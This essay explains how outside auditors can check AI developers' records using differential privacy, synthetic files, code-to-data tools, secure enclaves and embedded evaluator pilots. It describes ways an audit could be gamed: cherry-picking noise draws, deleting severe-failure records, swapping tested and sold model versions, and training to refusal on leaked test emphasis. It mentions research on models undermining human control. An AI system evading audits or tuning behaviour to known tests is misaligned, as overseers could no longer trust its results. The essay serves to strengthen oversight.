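The Bureau measures the remaining privacy loss with ρ, which suits bell-shaped noise better than ε does. The final setting, ρ = 2.63, corresponds to an ε of about 18.2 for replace-one neighbours with δ at one in 10 billion. This is well above the values under ten that Ponomareva and colleagues call reasonable. Some facts have stronger protection, such as which block within a block group a person lives in. Moving a person's record between those blocks would change only the block counts, which use 4% of the budget for people, so the guarantee for this fact is about ε = 3.2.

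The next table shows how the Bureau divided the privacy budget for data on people and the standard deviation of the noise it added to each area's total population. The last column gives the average error in the final totals when the Bureau tested the same settings on the 2010 census.

| Level | Share of budget | Noise on the total | Average final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 2.5% | none | 0 |
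| State | 35% | none | 0 |
| County | 11% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Tract | 17% | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Block group | 31% | 1.8 | 16.0 |
| Block | 4% | 89 | 4.9 |

### Errors in small areas

An error of two people in a county hardly matters. Census Bureau simulations suggest that the census miscounts a county's population by 964 people on average, because it misses some residents and counts others twice. For a block, the average miscount is 5.4 people, about the same as the error from TopDown. But the median inhabited block in 2010 had only 23 people, so an error of five is about a fifth of its population.

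A tree can make a single count much more accurate, as it did for the census block totals. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods*, found an average error of 39.1 people when they combined all the noisy measurements for each block, and 4.9 after the consistency step. The accurate total for the surrounding block group limits how many people its blocks can contain, and the ban on negative counts removes the most extreme values.

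Totals for official block groups were much less accurate than those for tracts, even though TopDown measured its own block groups very accurately. The Bureau had redrawn block group boundaries for the algorithm so that it could assemble towns from fewer units. An official block group is therefore made up of parts of the algorithm's units, and its total includes the error from each part.

The Bureau also gave American Indian and Alaska Native areas their own branches at the state level. Reservations often cross county lines, so their totals would otherwise have combined many noisy counts.

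The Bureau chose settings to keep the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population within five percentage points of the true share in at least 95% of areas. The final settings achieved this for places with as few as 200 people and for official block groups with as few as 450. Five points is a wide margin for an audit, since an error of that size could hide most of the 8-point gap in refusal rates between Spanish and English speakers in the earlier example.

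### How non-negative counts create bias

*Bias and Variance of Post-processing in Differential Privacy* (2020) proves that adjusting noisy counts to satisfy linear equations, such as the requirement that subgroup counts add up to the group's total, introduces no bias. Bias appears when the algorithm also forbids negative counts.

Each detailed count in a block has noise with a standard deviation of about 3.2. If the true count is zero, replacing negative results with zero leaves an average of about 1.25 people. A block with only ordinary homes has 252 possible combinations of age group, ethnicity and race, so this replacement would add more than 300 people to an empty block. TopDown prevents most of that increase by making the blocks add up to their parent's total, but any people it leaves in empty cells are taken from cells with larger counts.

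In the Bureau's test on 2010 data, the 191,175 habitable blocks where the census had counted nobody gained an average of 2.7 people each, or about 525,000 in total. Half of the blocks with at least 1,000 residents lost 26 people or more. The bias also depended on diversity, with official block groups in the least diverse fifth gaining 1.7 people on average and those in the most diverse fifth losing 2.9.

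Running the algorithm again with fresh noise does not remove these errors. Kenny and colleagues compared two independent runs and found that areas tended to have similar errors both times. The correlation reached 0.63 for the voting-age population of towns and cities. They squared this figure and concluded that about 40% of the variation is systematic. That is probably too low, because if each error is a fixed bias plus independent noise, the systematic share equals the correlation itself, or 63%.

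A synthetic file of chatbot failures would probably have the same pattern, with a few cases of failure types that never happened and too few cases of the most common types. A second release from the same records would repeat much of the error, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that either was accurate.

### The argument over the noisy measurements

In August 2021, 62 researchers sent the Bureau a letter requesting the noisy measurement files, which contain the counts from before the consistency step. The Bureau initially refused to release them. *Making Differential Privacy Work for Census Data Users* (2023) argues that data users need the files to understand and correct the bias, which some of the Bureau's own staff had warned about. For example, averaging the noisy totals for the 191,175 empty blocks would usually give a result within about 0.2 people of zero, instead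 of 2.7.

After this pressure, the Census Bureau released the files for its 2010 test data in April 2023 and for the 2020 redistricting data that June, without further privacy loss.

Kenny and colleagues found the files too noisy to use without a statistical model of the errors, especially for Hispanic and multiracial populations, whose totals combine many separate counts. They judged the final data more favorably. Counts of racial groups were nearly unbiased on average, accuracy was similar to that of the old swapping method, and the errors were generally no larger than other errors in the census. They advise caution with small areas.

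In *Noisy Measurements Are Important, the Design of Census Products Is Much More Important*, Abowd (2023) replied that the critics had focused on the wrong part of the system. He argued that the Census Bureau should design the noise around the tables it publishes, which would let it take fewer noisy measurements, avoid the bias from post-processing and state the uncertainty of each published number. For an AI audit, this means using pre-specified counts for questions the auditor knows in advance.

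### Half of Facebook's US users

In February 2020, Facebook and Social Science One, a programme that gives academics access to company data, released a dataset about links shared on Facebook. According to the announcement in infoDOCKET's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research*, they processed about a billion gigabytes of raw data into more than 10 trillion numbers describing 38 million links that users had shared between January 2017 and July 2019.

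For each link, researchers received counts of views, clicks, shares, comments and reactions, broken down by attributes such as country, age, gender and political leaning. Facebook added noise to the counts for differential privacy and included only links with more than 100 public shares. This threshold has the same effect as pruning in a partition tree. A link with 90 public shares is missing, however many people saw it, so the remaining links are not a representative sample. A 2021 research note showed that the threshold could greatly distort even basic descriptive statistics.

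That September, the New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) revealed a much larger problem. The dataset covered only about half of Facebook's US users because Facebook had accidentally left out everyone whose political leaning it could not detect. By then, researchers had used the data in many studies of misinformation.

Fabio Giglietto, a professor at the University of Urbino, found the error when he noticed that the dataset did not match a report on widely viewed content that Facebook had published in August, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021). Facebook blamed a technical error and apologised. It later gave corrected data to the team behind the research note on the threshold, who repeated their analysis and published an addendum.

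Researchers missed the loss of half the US users because they had no independent figure for how large the counts should be, and the counts from the remaining users looked plausible. Privacy noise did not hide the error, since noise large enough to do so would have made the dataset useless. The missing users were probably less politically polarised than those included, so the omission could distort comparisons as well as totals.

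An AI developer could make a similar mistake. Suppose its software drops the 2% of conversations whose language it cannot identify, leaving 980,000 out of a million. An auditor would notice only if they knew the true total from another source. The gap would then be obvious, because privacy noise at ε = 1 changes the total by only about three.

For rare failures, even a second source may not be enough to tell whether records are missing. Suppose the developer's incident reports list 5 severe failures, but a private count shows only 2. Records might be missing, but if the count has noise of scale 2, then 11% of the time noise alone would lower it by at least 3.

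Giglietto's comparison also depended on another Facebook publication. If Facebook had left the same users out of both the dataset and that publication, the figures might have matched. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor and former co-chair of Social Science One, argued that the incident showed why governments need to make social media companies share data securely with independent researchers. Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data* quotes him and reports that the dataset contained 42 trillion numbers by then.

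### Testing Israel's birth records before release

In February 2024, Israel's Ministry of Health published a synthetic version of its records of 165,915 single births in 2014. In *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births*, Hod and Canetti (2024) explain how they designed the release with officials and medical researchers. Each row gives the month of birth, the mother's age, her number of live births so far, the week of pregnancy, and the baby's sex and weight.

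The group first agreed on eight acceptance criteria, each with a maximum error. A program then chose settings at random from a fixed list, generated a synthetic file with PrivBayes, and compared it with the real records. It repeated this until a file met every criterion.

These tests also use privacy budget, because their results depend on the real records. Each attempt used ε = 4 to generate the file and 0.99 to test it. Normally, the losses from failed attempts would add up. Hod and Canetti used a private selection method that publishes only the successful attempt. Its total privacy loss is twice that of a single attempt, however many attempts are made. The total was therefore ε = 2 × (4 + 0.99) = 9.98, under replace-one neighbours.

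| Acceptance criterion | Limit | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error in any count, as a share of all births | 1% | 0.44% |
| Largest ratio between real and synthetic counts in a single column | 1.4 | 1.28 |
| Largest error in a group's average number of births per mother | 0.3 | −0.01 |
| Largest error in a group's average birth weight | 100 g | 28.6 g |
| Largest error in a group's average week of pregnancy | 1 week | 0.06 weeks |
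| Total error in the coefficients of a model predicting birth weight | 30 | 27.2 |
| Difference in that model's average prediction error | 5 g | 0.35 g |
| Synthetic records that cannot be paired with a similar real one | 5% | 3.9% |

The results include privacy noise, which is why one of them is negative. Users can use them to judge roughly how far to trust the data. An error of 28.6 grams in one group's average, for example, means that a difference between two groups could be wrong by about 57 grams.

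The criteria provide much less assurance about rare cases. An error of 0.44% is about 730 births, so a smaller group could be missing altogether without pushing the error above 0.44%. The second criterion protects small categories within a column, such as very light babies, but not combinations of columns, such as very light babies with teenage mothers.

Before generating the data, Hod and Canetti also deliberately dropped up to 1.5% of the real records because they had missing values or were rare, extreme or implausible. Officials insisted that no synthetic row be unique, although this did not strengthen the formal privacy guarantee. To meet this requirement, the method deletes half of the unique rows and duplicates the others. Hod and Canetti warn users that the quality guarantees do not cover the analysis of outliers. An auditor could not use such a file to look for a failure that happened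 once.

PrivBayes did far better here than in the experiments by Zaccour and colleagues, where it hid large racial gaps. The birth data had only six columns, and Hod and Canetti narrowed the settings by testing them on similar public data from the US. They also corrected the flaw that Stadler and colleagues had found in the PrivBayes software, which took each column's range from the real records.

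Even so, they found after the release that one test had used half the correct sensitivity. They doubled the stated privacy loss for that test and corrected the code, which is public. An auditor would have more trouble spotting such a mistake in a developer's private code.

An AI developer could use the same approach to test, for example, whether the gap in refusal rates between languages in the synthetic file is within one percentage point of the real gap. This would detect a generator's failure to preserve the relation between language and refusal, but not an error like Facebook's, because the tests compare the synthetic file only with the records the developer put in.

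### Running an analysis on the real records

A validation server lets researchers develop an analysis on synthetic data and then have the data's owner run it on the real records. The US Census Bureau has offered this for the SIPP Synthetic Beta, which is based on a household survey. Stanley and Totty, in *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, explain that the owner returns the output after checking that it does not reveal confidential information. Under the dataset's terms, the Bureau validates results for free when it has the resources, and does not guarantee unvalidated results.

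Having staff check every output is slow, so some institutions want to automate this. *Protecting Privacy and Expanding Access in a Modern Administrative Tax Data System* outlines a plan by the Urban Institute, a research organisation, and the US tax agency to combine synthetic tax records with a validation server. The Urban Institute (2024) finished a working prototype early that year. The prototype automatically adds noise to results before returning them.

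This arrangement can save a lot of privacy budget. Suppose an auditor wants to try fifty ways of breaking down refusals, with a total budget of ε = 1 for the answers. If the auditor sends all fifty counts to the server, each needs noise of scale 50. If the auditor explores the synthetic file first and sends only the two most important counts, each needs noise of scale 2. But the auditor may never think to ask about a failure that is missing from the synthetic file.

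A verification server reveals less, since it tells researchers only how close their synthetic result is to the real one. That can still leak information, as *Differentially Private Verification of Survey-Weighted Estimates* (2024) points out. If a server gave exact answers, an auditor could find the true number of severe failures by submitting one guess after another. The paper proposes a differentially private measure of similarity for data from complex surveys.

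One general way to make such a check private is to split the real records at random into groups and count how many groups agree with the synthetic result. Suppose a synthetic file has a refusal gap of 4 percentage points between languages, while the real gap is 8. If the developer divides a million conversations into 100 groups, almost none would have a gap between 2 and 6 points. Adding one conversation changes the result for at most one group, so noise of scale 1 is enough at ε = 1, and the auditor would easily see from the noisy count that the synthetic gap is wrong.

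The same check fails for rare events. If the real data have four severe failures and the synthetic file has none, at least 96 of the 100 groups also contain none, so they match the file.

### Comparing these releases with an AI audit

The Facebook release is the closest to an AI audit because outsiders studied the company's platform using data the company provided. The Census Bureau and Israel's Ministry of Health have less reason to hide particular findings. An AI developer might benefit from an error that removes severe failures from the data, and an outsider could not easily tell whether it was deliberate.

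Researchers studying the census also had unusually good reference data. Swapping had left each block's population unchanged, so the correct 2010 totals were public. The Bureau also published its code, its settings and the results of two independent runs on the 2010 records. AI developers could offer auditors similar data by applying their method to an old log and publishing the log's exact main counts, if they could do so without compromising users' privacy.

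Both governments had time to prepare, and the people in their data rarely appeared more than once. The Bureau began work on TopDown in 2016 and published the redistricting data in 2021. A chatbot developer may need to supply logs every month, with hundreds of conversations from the same user, so a privacy guarantee for each conversation would protect that user much less than someone who appears once.

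The census and birth releases also used privacy budgets so large that a direct count of rare failures would be almost exact. Even so, at least one count in the synthetic birth records was off by about 730.

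## Pilots of secure access, and secrets that differential privacy does not protect

In the census, Facebook and Israeli birth data, individuals needed protection. AI companies and their auditors also have secrets about whole datasets, such as which dangers a set of test questions focuses on. Noise that hides any single question does little to protect such a secret. Several recent projects keep the sensitive material in place and let the auditor, or the auditor's code, work with it there.

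### A secret that 300 questions share

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 secret questions for testing whether a model gives dangerous help with biology, and 300 of them probe the same laboratory method. The evaluator publishes a histogram of the questions by method, with ε = 1 and one question as the privacy unit. The noise has scale 1, so the published count for that method falls between 297 and 303 95% of the time. Anyone who sees the histogram learns which method the test concentrates on. A developer could then train its model to refuse questions about that method and neglect the others.

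The guarantee still holds, because the histogram reveals very little about whether any particular question was in the set. But the secret was the emphasis on one method, which an accurate histogram is designed to show.

A smaller ε doesn't solve the problem. At ε = 0.1, the count is still between 270 and 330 most of the time. Removing all 300 questions can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^(300ε), so the evaluator would need ε = 1/300 to limit that factor to 2.72. The noise would then have scale 300 and a 95% margin of about 900, in a set of only 1,000 questions.

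The category names can also reveal the secret, since the noise protects the counts but not the names. Synthetic text doesn't reliably hide it either. In the experiment with invented creatures, private fine-tuning lost most of the facts that about 200 records shared, but the privacy guarantee doesn't require that loss, and a better generator would preserve the dangerous method.

Other privacy definitions do cover secrets about a whole dataset. Under the Pufferfish framework, the data holder lists pairs of facts that outsiders should be unable to tell apart, such as "this method accounts for 10% of the questions" and "it accounts for 30%". The holder also states which distributions the data might have come from. For each distribution, any output must be almost equally likely whichever fact in a pair is true. Attribute privacy applies this approach to summary properties of a dataset.

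This protection makes other results less accurate. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the questions about the dangerous method and 20% of the rest. If 10% of the 1,000 questions are about the method, the model refuses 270 in total, and if 30% are, it refuses 410. Anyone who knows the two refusal rates could therefore calculate the share of questions about the method from the total number of refusals. Hiding the difference between 270 and 410 at ε = 1 requires noise with a scale of about 140 refusals, or 14 percentage points, which would make the overall refusal rate too inaccurate to use as an audit finding. Unlike differential privacy, the protection also depends on the holder's assumptions about where the data came from.

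### What each side wants to hide

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a privacy conflict between evaluators and developers. The evaluator needs information that the developer wants to keep private, and the developer may want information that the evaluator needs to keep private.

Evaluators hide their questions partly to keep them out of training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of the 31 models it examined. To avoid a leak, OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test, not on the fully secret questions. Questions about cyberattacks or weapons may also contain dangerous information, which is another reason to hide them.

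Developers want to hide model weights, training methods, safeguards and training data. Some of these secrets are aggregates, as is the evaluator's emphasis on one method. If one business customer's product accounts for 300,000 of a developer's million conversations, a differentially private table of conversations by product reveals that share almost exactly.

Bucknall and colleagues also point out that a developer could gain by letting evaluators test one version of a model and selling another. They suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier, which would let evaluators check that the version they tested is the one being sold, without revealing how the model works.

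### Sending the code to the data

An auditor who cannot receive the records can send the data holder a program to run on them, as researchers do with validation servers for government statistics. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has developed an open-source tool for this called PySyft. The auditor writes a program and tests it on mock data from the holder, which has the same columns as the real data but invented values. The holder then reviews the program and, if the holder approves, runs it on the real data and returns the result.

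*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes an early trial with the French video platform Dailymotion. In 2023, outside researchers used PySyft to examine how strongly the platform's algorithm recommended different videos. They found that it did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive ones. The researchers never saw the underlying data, which spared both sides a long legal review. Beers and Toner say the same arrangement could let researchers check a chatbot's logs for toxic answers.

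OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* reports a similar project with EleutherAI, an AI research group. EleutherAI hosted more than 200,000 training documents. Some came from a non-public collection with a lot of material on three biological agents, which were relatively harmless stand-ins for dangerous pathogens. The evaluator wrote a keyword search to find documents about the agents.

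| Search term | Share of documents returned | Returned documents that were relevant | Relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 0.01% | 79% | 79% |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 0.03% | 11% | 60% |
| "influenza" | 0.03% | 21% | 57% |

The errors came from the search method, which OpenMined chose for simplicity, not from the restricted access. Even this crude search found most of the documents on a subject that appeared in about one in 10,000 documents. A partition tree or a private text generator would probably have lost a subject that rare.

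EleutherAI inspected the results and gave the evaluator only a summary, so the evaluator could not read the missed documents to find out why the search had failed. OpenMined concludes that evaluators should measure how well their programs work before sending them. The project also relied on EleutherAI to run the approved program on the promised data, and OpenMined leaves proving that it did so to future work.

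### Running the test in a sealed computer

A secure enclave can provide part of that proof. It is a protected area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the company that owns the machine cannot read what is inside. Trask and colleagues explain how two parties who distrust each other can use one:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses a key derived from them to sign a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all the software running in the enclave.
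2. Both parties compare this fingerprint with the one they expect. They can calculate the expected fingerprint themselves if the software is open source and always produces an identical program when someone rebuilds it.
3. Each party includes a new random number in its request, and the signed reply has to contain it. This stops anyone from reusing an old reply.
4. If everything matches, the developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
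5. The enclave runs only code that both parties have approved, and releases the result to whichever of them they agreed should have it.

OpenMined tried this in 2024 with the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the developer Anthropic. According to Beers and Toner, the evaluation took under two hours once the model and the questions were in the enclave. But the test protected no real secrets, because the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released publicly in 2019, and the questions came from a public biology dataset. Trask and colleagues report that the test used five rows of that dataset.

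*Double Blind Evals* describes the first trial in which both the model's weights and the test questions were secret. The model was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had processed these questions before. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, encrypted the questions and judged the model's answers. In a separate test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own secret questions about harmful content in the local context.

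The paper does not report how the model scored, so the trial shows only that such an evaluation is possible. The paper also reports no measurement of the extra computing required, and its figure of less than 5% comes from a 2023 article by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than the extra computing.

The trial also fell short of its design. The design lets each party hide parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only approved functions that cannot send data out. Google could not rewrite Gemini's software to meet this condition, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could neither inspect nor check against the approved list. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical program. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what software was running. An enclave is supposed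 to protect its users from the cloud provider unless the provider colludes with the chip manufacturer. Here, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, and the evaluators had to trust it more than the design intends.

The model was small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Trask and colleagues say that the largest models will need clusters of connected enclaves, which they have not yet built.

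### Noise on the answers

An enclave hides the records while a program runs, but it does not limit what the program's answers reveal. An auditor could find one user's number of severe failures by running two programs that each look harmless and subtracting one answer from the other. A dishonest auditor could also hide data inside an answer. An average printed to 15 decimal places has enough digits to encode a ten-letter password from one of the transcripts.

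The developer can prevent this by having the enclave add noise to each answer before releasing it and track the privacy budget. Neither trick then reveals much about a single user, provided there is enough noise to mask all of a user's conversations, not just one. None of the pilots above reports adding such noise.

This combination avoids the grading errors that a synthetic file inherits from the developer, because the auditor's program can read the original transcripts. An auditor could run their own grader on all one million conversations and receive a count of severe failures accurate to within 3 at ε = 1, with one conversation as the privacy unit. The grader would have to judge each conversation separately, so that removing one could not change the grades of others.

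### METR's access to Anthropic

Some auditors now work inside the companies and can see much of the material directly. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

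Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. METR's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

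Earlier terms gave Anthropic more control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Redactions had a much larger effect on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had announced in October. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

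Differential privacy could not have replaced those redactions. A competitor would want to know how quickly a company's research is progressing, and noise that hides one record barely changes a figure like that. But if METR found a problem in customers' conversations, it could publish a noisy count of the affected users without exposing any of them.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies whether models deceive their developers) and Goodfire (which analyses models' internal workings). A year earlier, under the terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside assessors had to get the company's written approval before they published.

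The four arrangements differ in scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for the others. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks more like contract work than an audit.

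Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a few models, read their unedited reasoning, and review selected tests and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

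Transluce controls what its report says, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction could hide an entire category of failures, including those of unreleased agents. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

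According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. Apollo Research can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

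### How the routes compare

The table compares a synthetic file with the two alternatives for the five kinds of question that auditors ask. The middle column assumes that the developer adds noise to every answer, and the last column applies only to records the company lets the auditor see.

| Question | Synthetic file | Auditor's code on the real records | Auditor inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
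| Overall rates | Usually accurate | Accurate | Exact |
| Subgroup comparisons | Accurate if the method measured those columns together | Accurate for all but small groups | Exact |
| Relations between attributes | Accurate if the method measured those columns together | Accurate if the auditor asks about them | Exact |
| Tail quantities | Small counts usually lost | Small counts within about 3 at ε = 1, but no worst case | Exact, including the worst case |
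| Individual records | None | None | Readable, but often not publishable |

An auditor inside the company does best on every row and is the only one of the three who can read a severe failure and look for its cause. But each arrangement covers only a handful of people and limited material. The transcripts in Transluce's pilot come from training and evaluation runs, so auditors may not be able to use them to learn how ChatGPT treats Spanish speakers. Other researchers also cannot repeat the work, whereas anyone with a synthetic file can check a calculation made from it.

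Sending code works well for tail events that the auditor can describe in advance. It works less well for open-ended exploration, because each answer uses privacy budget and the developer may have to review each program. Beers and Toner note that in every trial so far, the model owner could reject any question, and they suggest laws requiring companies to allow important research.

The routes can also be combined. Someone inside the company could read transcripts of a few severe failures, notice that they all involve the same misread instruction, and write a program that detects this failure. The company could then run the program on all its logs every month and publish a pre-specified count with noise added. The public would learn how often the failure occurs without anyone having to publish a transcript.

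### Was the method the stated one?

An auditor who receives only a synthetic file must trust that the developer followed the stated method. The definition of differential privacy does not help, because it limits how much a release can reveal but does not require it to reveal anything. A developer could invent the whole file without looking at the records and still satisfy the definition at ε = 0. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) avoids this problem by assuming that a regulator or trusted service adds the noise, or can verify how the developer added it.

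Fixing the method in advance removes many opportunities to cheat. Before anyone draws noise, the developer can give the auditor a written plan that covers the cell boundaries, the noise scale on each level, the consistency rule and any records it intends to drop or give less weight. In the example with four severity bands, such a plan would have stopped the developer from choosing the rule that deleted the most severe band. However, Burnat and Davidson show that a known plan can lead a developer to put less effort into reducing the harms that the audit measures poorly, though it need not.

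If the developer also publishes the noisy counts from before the consistency step, the auditor can test whether the noise has the stated scale. Some cells must be empty, such as those for conversations that took place before the model version was released, so their noisy counts are entirely noise. With 100 such cells and a stated scale of 6, the average absolute value of the counts should be between about 4.8 and 7.2. An average of 20 would show that something had gone wrong. This test can expose honest mistakes, but a dishonest developer could pass it by adding the right noise to the empty cells and something else to the others.

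A developer could also follow the plan many times and publish only the result it likes best. Trask and colleagues cite a similar practice in public rankings, where one AI company tested 27 private versions of its model and published the one that scored highest. With noise of scale 1, a true count of three severe failures has a 2.5% chance of coming out as zero or less. A developer that draws the noise 100 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one such result. Repeated drawing also weakens the privacy guarantee, because the developer looks at the results before choosing which one to publish.

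An enclave can prevent this if it draws the noise itself, runs once on each dataset, and publishes a signed record of every run. The signature would also show that the enclave ran the agreed program. A developer that already lets auditors send code to an enclave could use the same equipment to produce the synthetic file. The auditor cannot supply the random numbers instead, because an auditor who knew them could subtract the noise and recover the exact counts.

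### Were all the records there?

A signed record of the program cannot show that the developer gave the program every conversation. Half of Facebook's US users were missing from its dataset, and they would have been missing if the dataset had been held in an enclave.

The developer could make later omissions detectable by publishing a fingerprint of each day's log at the end of the day. A Merkle tree, a standard construction, combines the fingerprints of all the conversations into one. The developer can then prove that a given conversation is in the log without revealing the others, and the enclave can reject any input that does not match the published fingerprint.

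The auditor can test whether the log was complete to begin with by talking to the chatbot through ordinary accounts and later asking for proof that the log contains those conversations. This does not reduce any other user's privacy. If the developer's software had dropped a random 2% of all conversations, an auditor with 150 test conversations would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, since the chance that all 150 were kept is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%.

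Random tests would miss a developer that removed only severe failures. The auditor would have to provoke some severe failures and check that the records include them. If the developer had deleted half of all severe failures at random, checking for five provoked ones would reveal the deletion 97% of the time. The developer must not be able to recognise the auditor's accounts, or it could keep the auditor's conversations and delete others. An outsider has no such accounts for internal agent runs, so could not test those records this way.

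An auditor with access to the real records could read a sample to check them. A random sample is good for finding widespread grading errors but can easily miss rare ones. If an auditor reads 300 conversations that the developer graded as harmless and finds no severe failure, up to 1% of such conversations could still be severe, or about 10,000 in a million. The auditor would learn more from conversations that the developer excluded from the file, those graded just below the threshold for severe failures, and those that users reported.

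Auditors have not yet combined all these pieces. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, and at the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible, and they recommended that the leading developers begin trials of the methods those levels would need.
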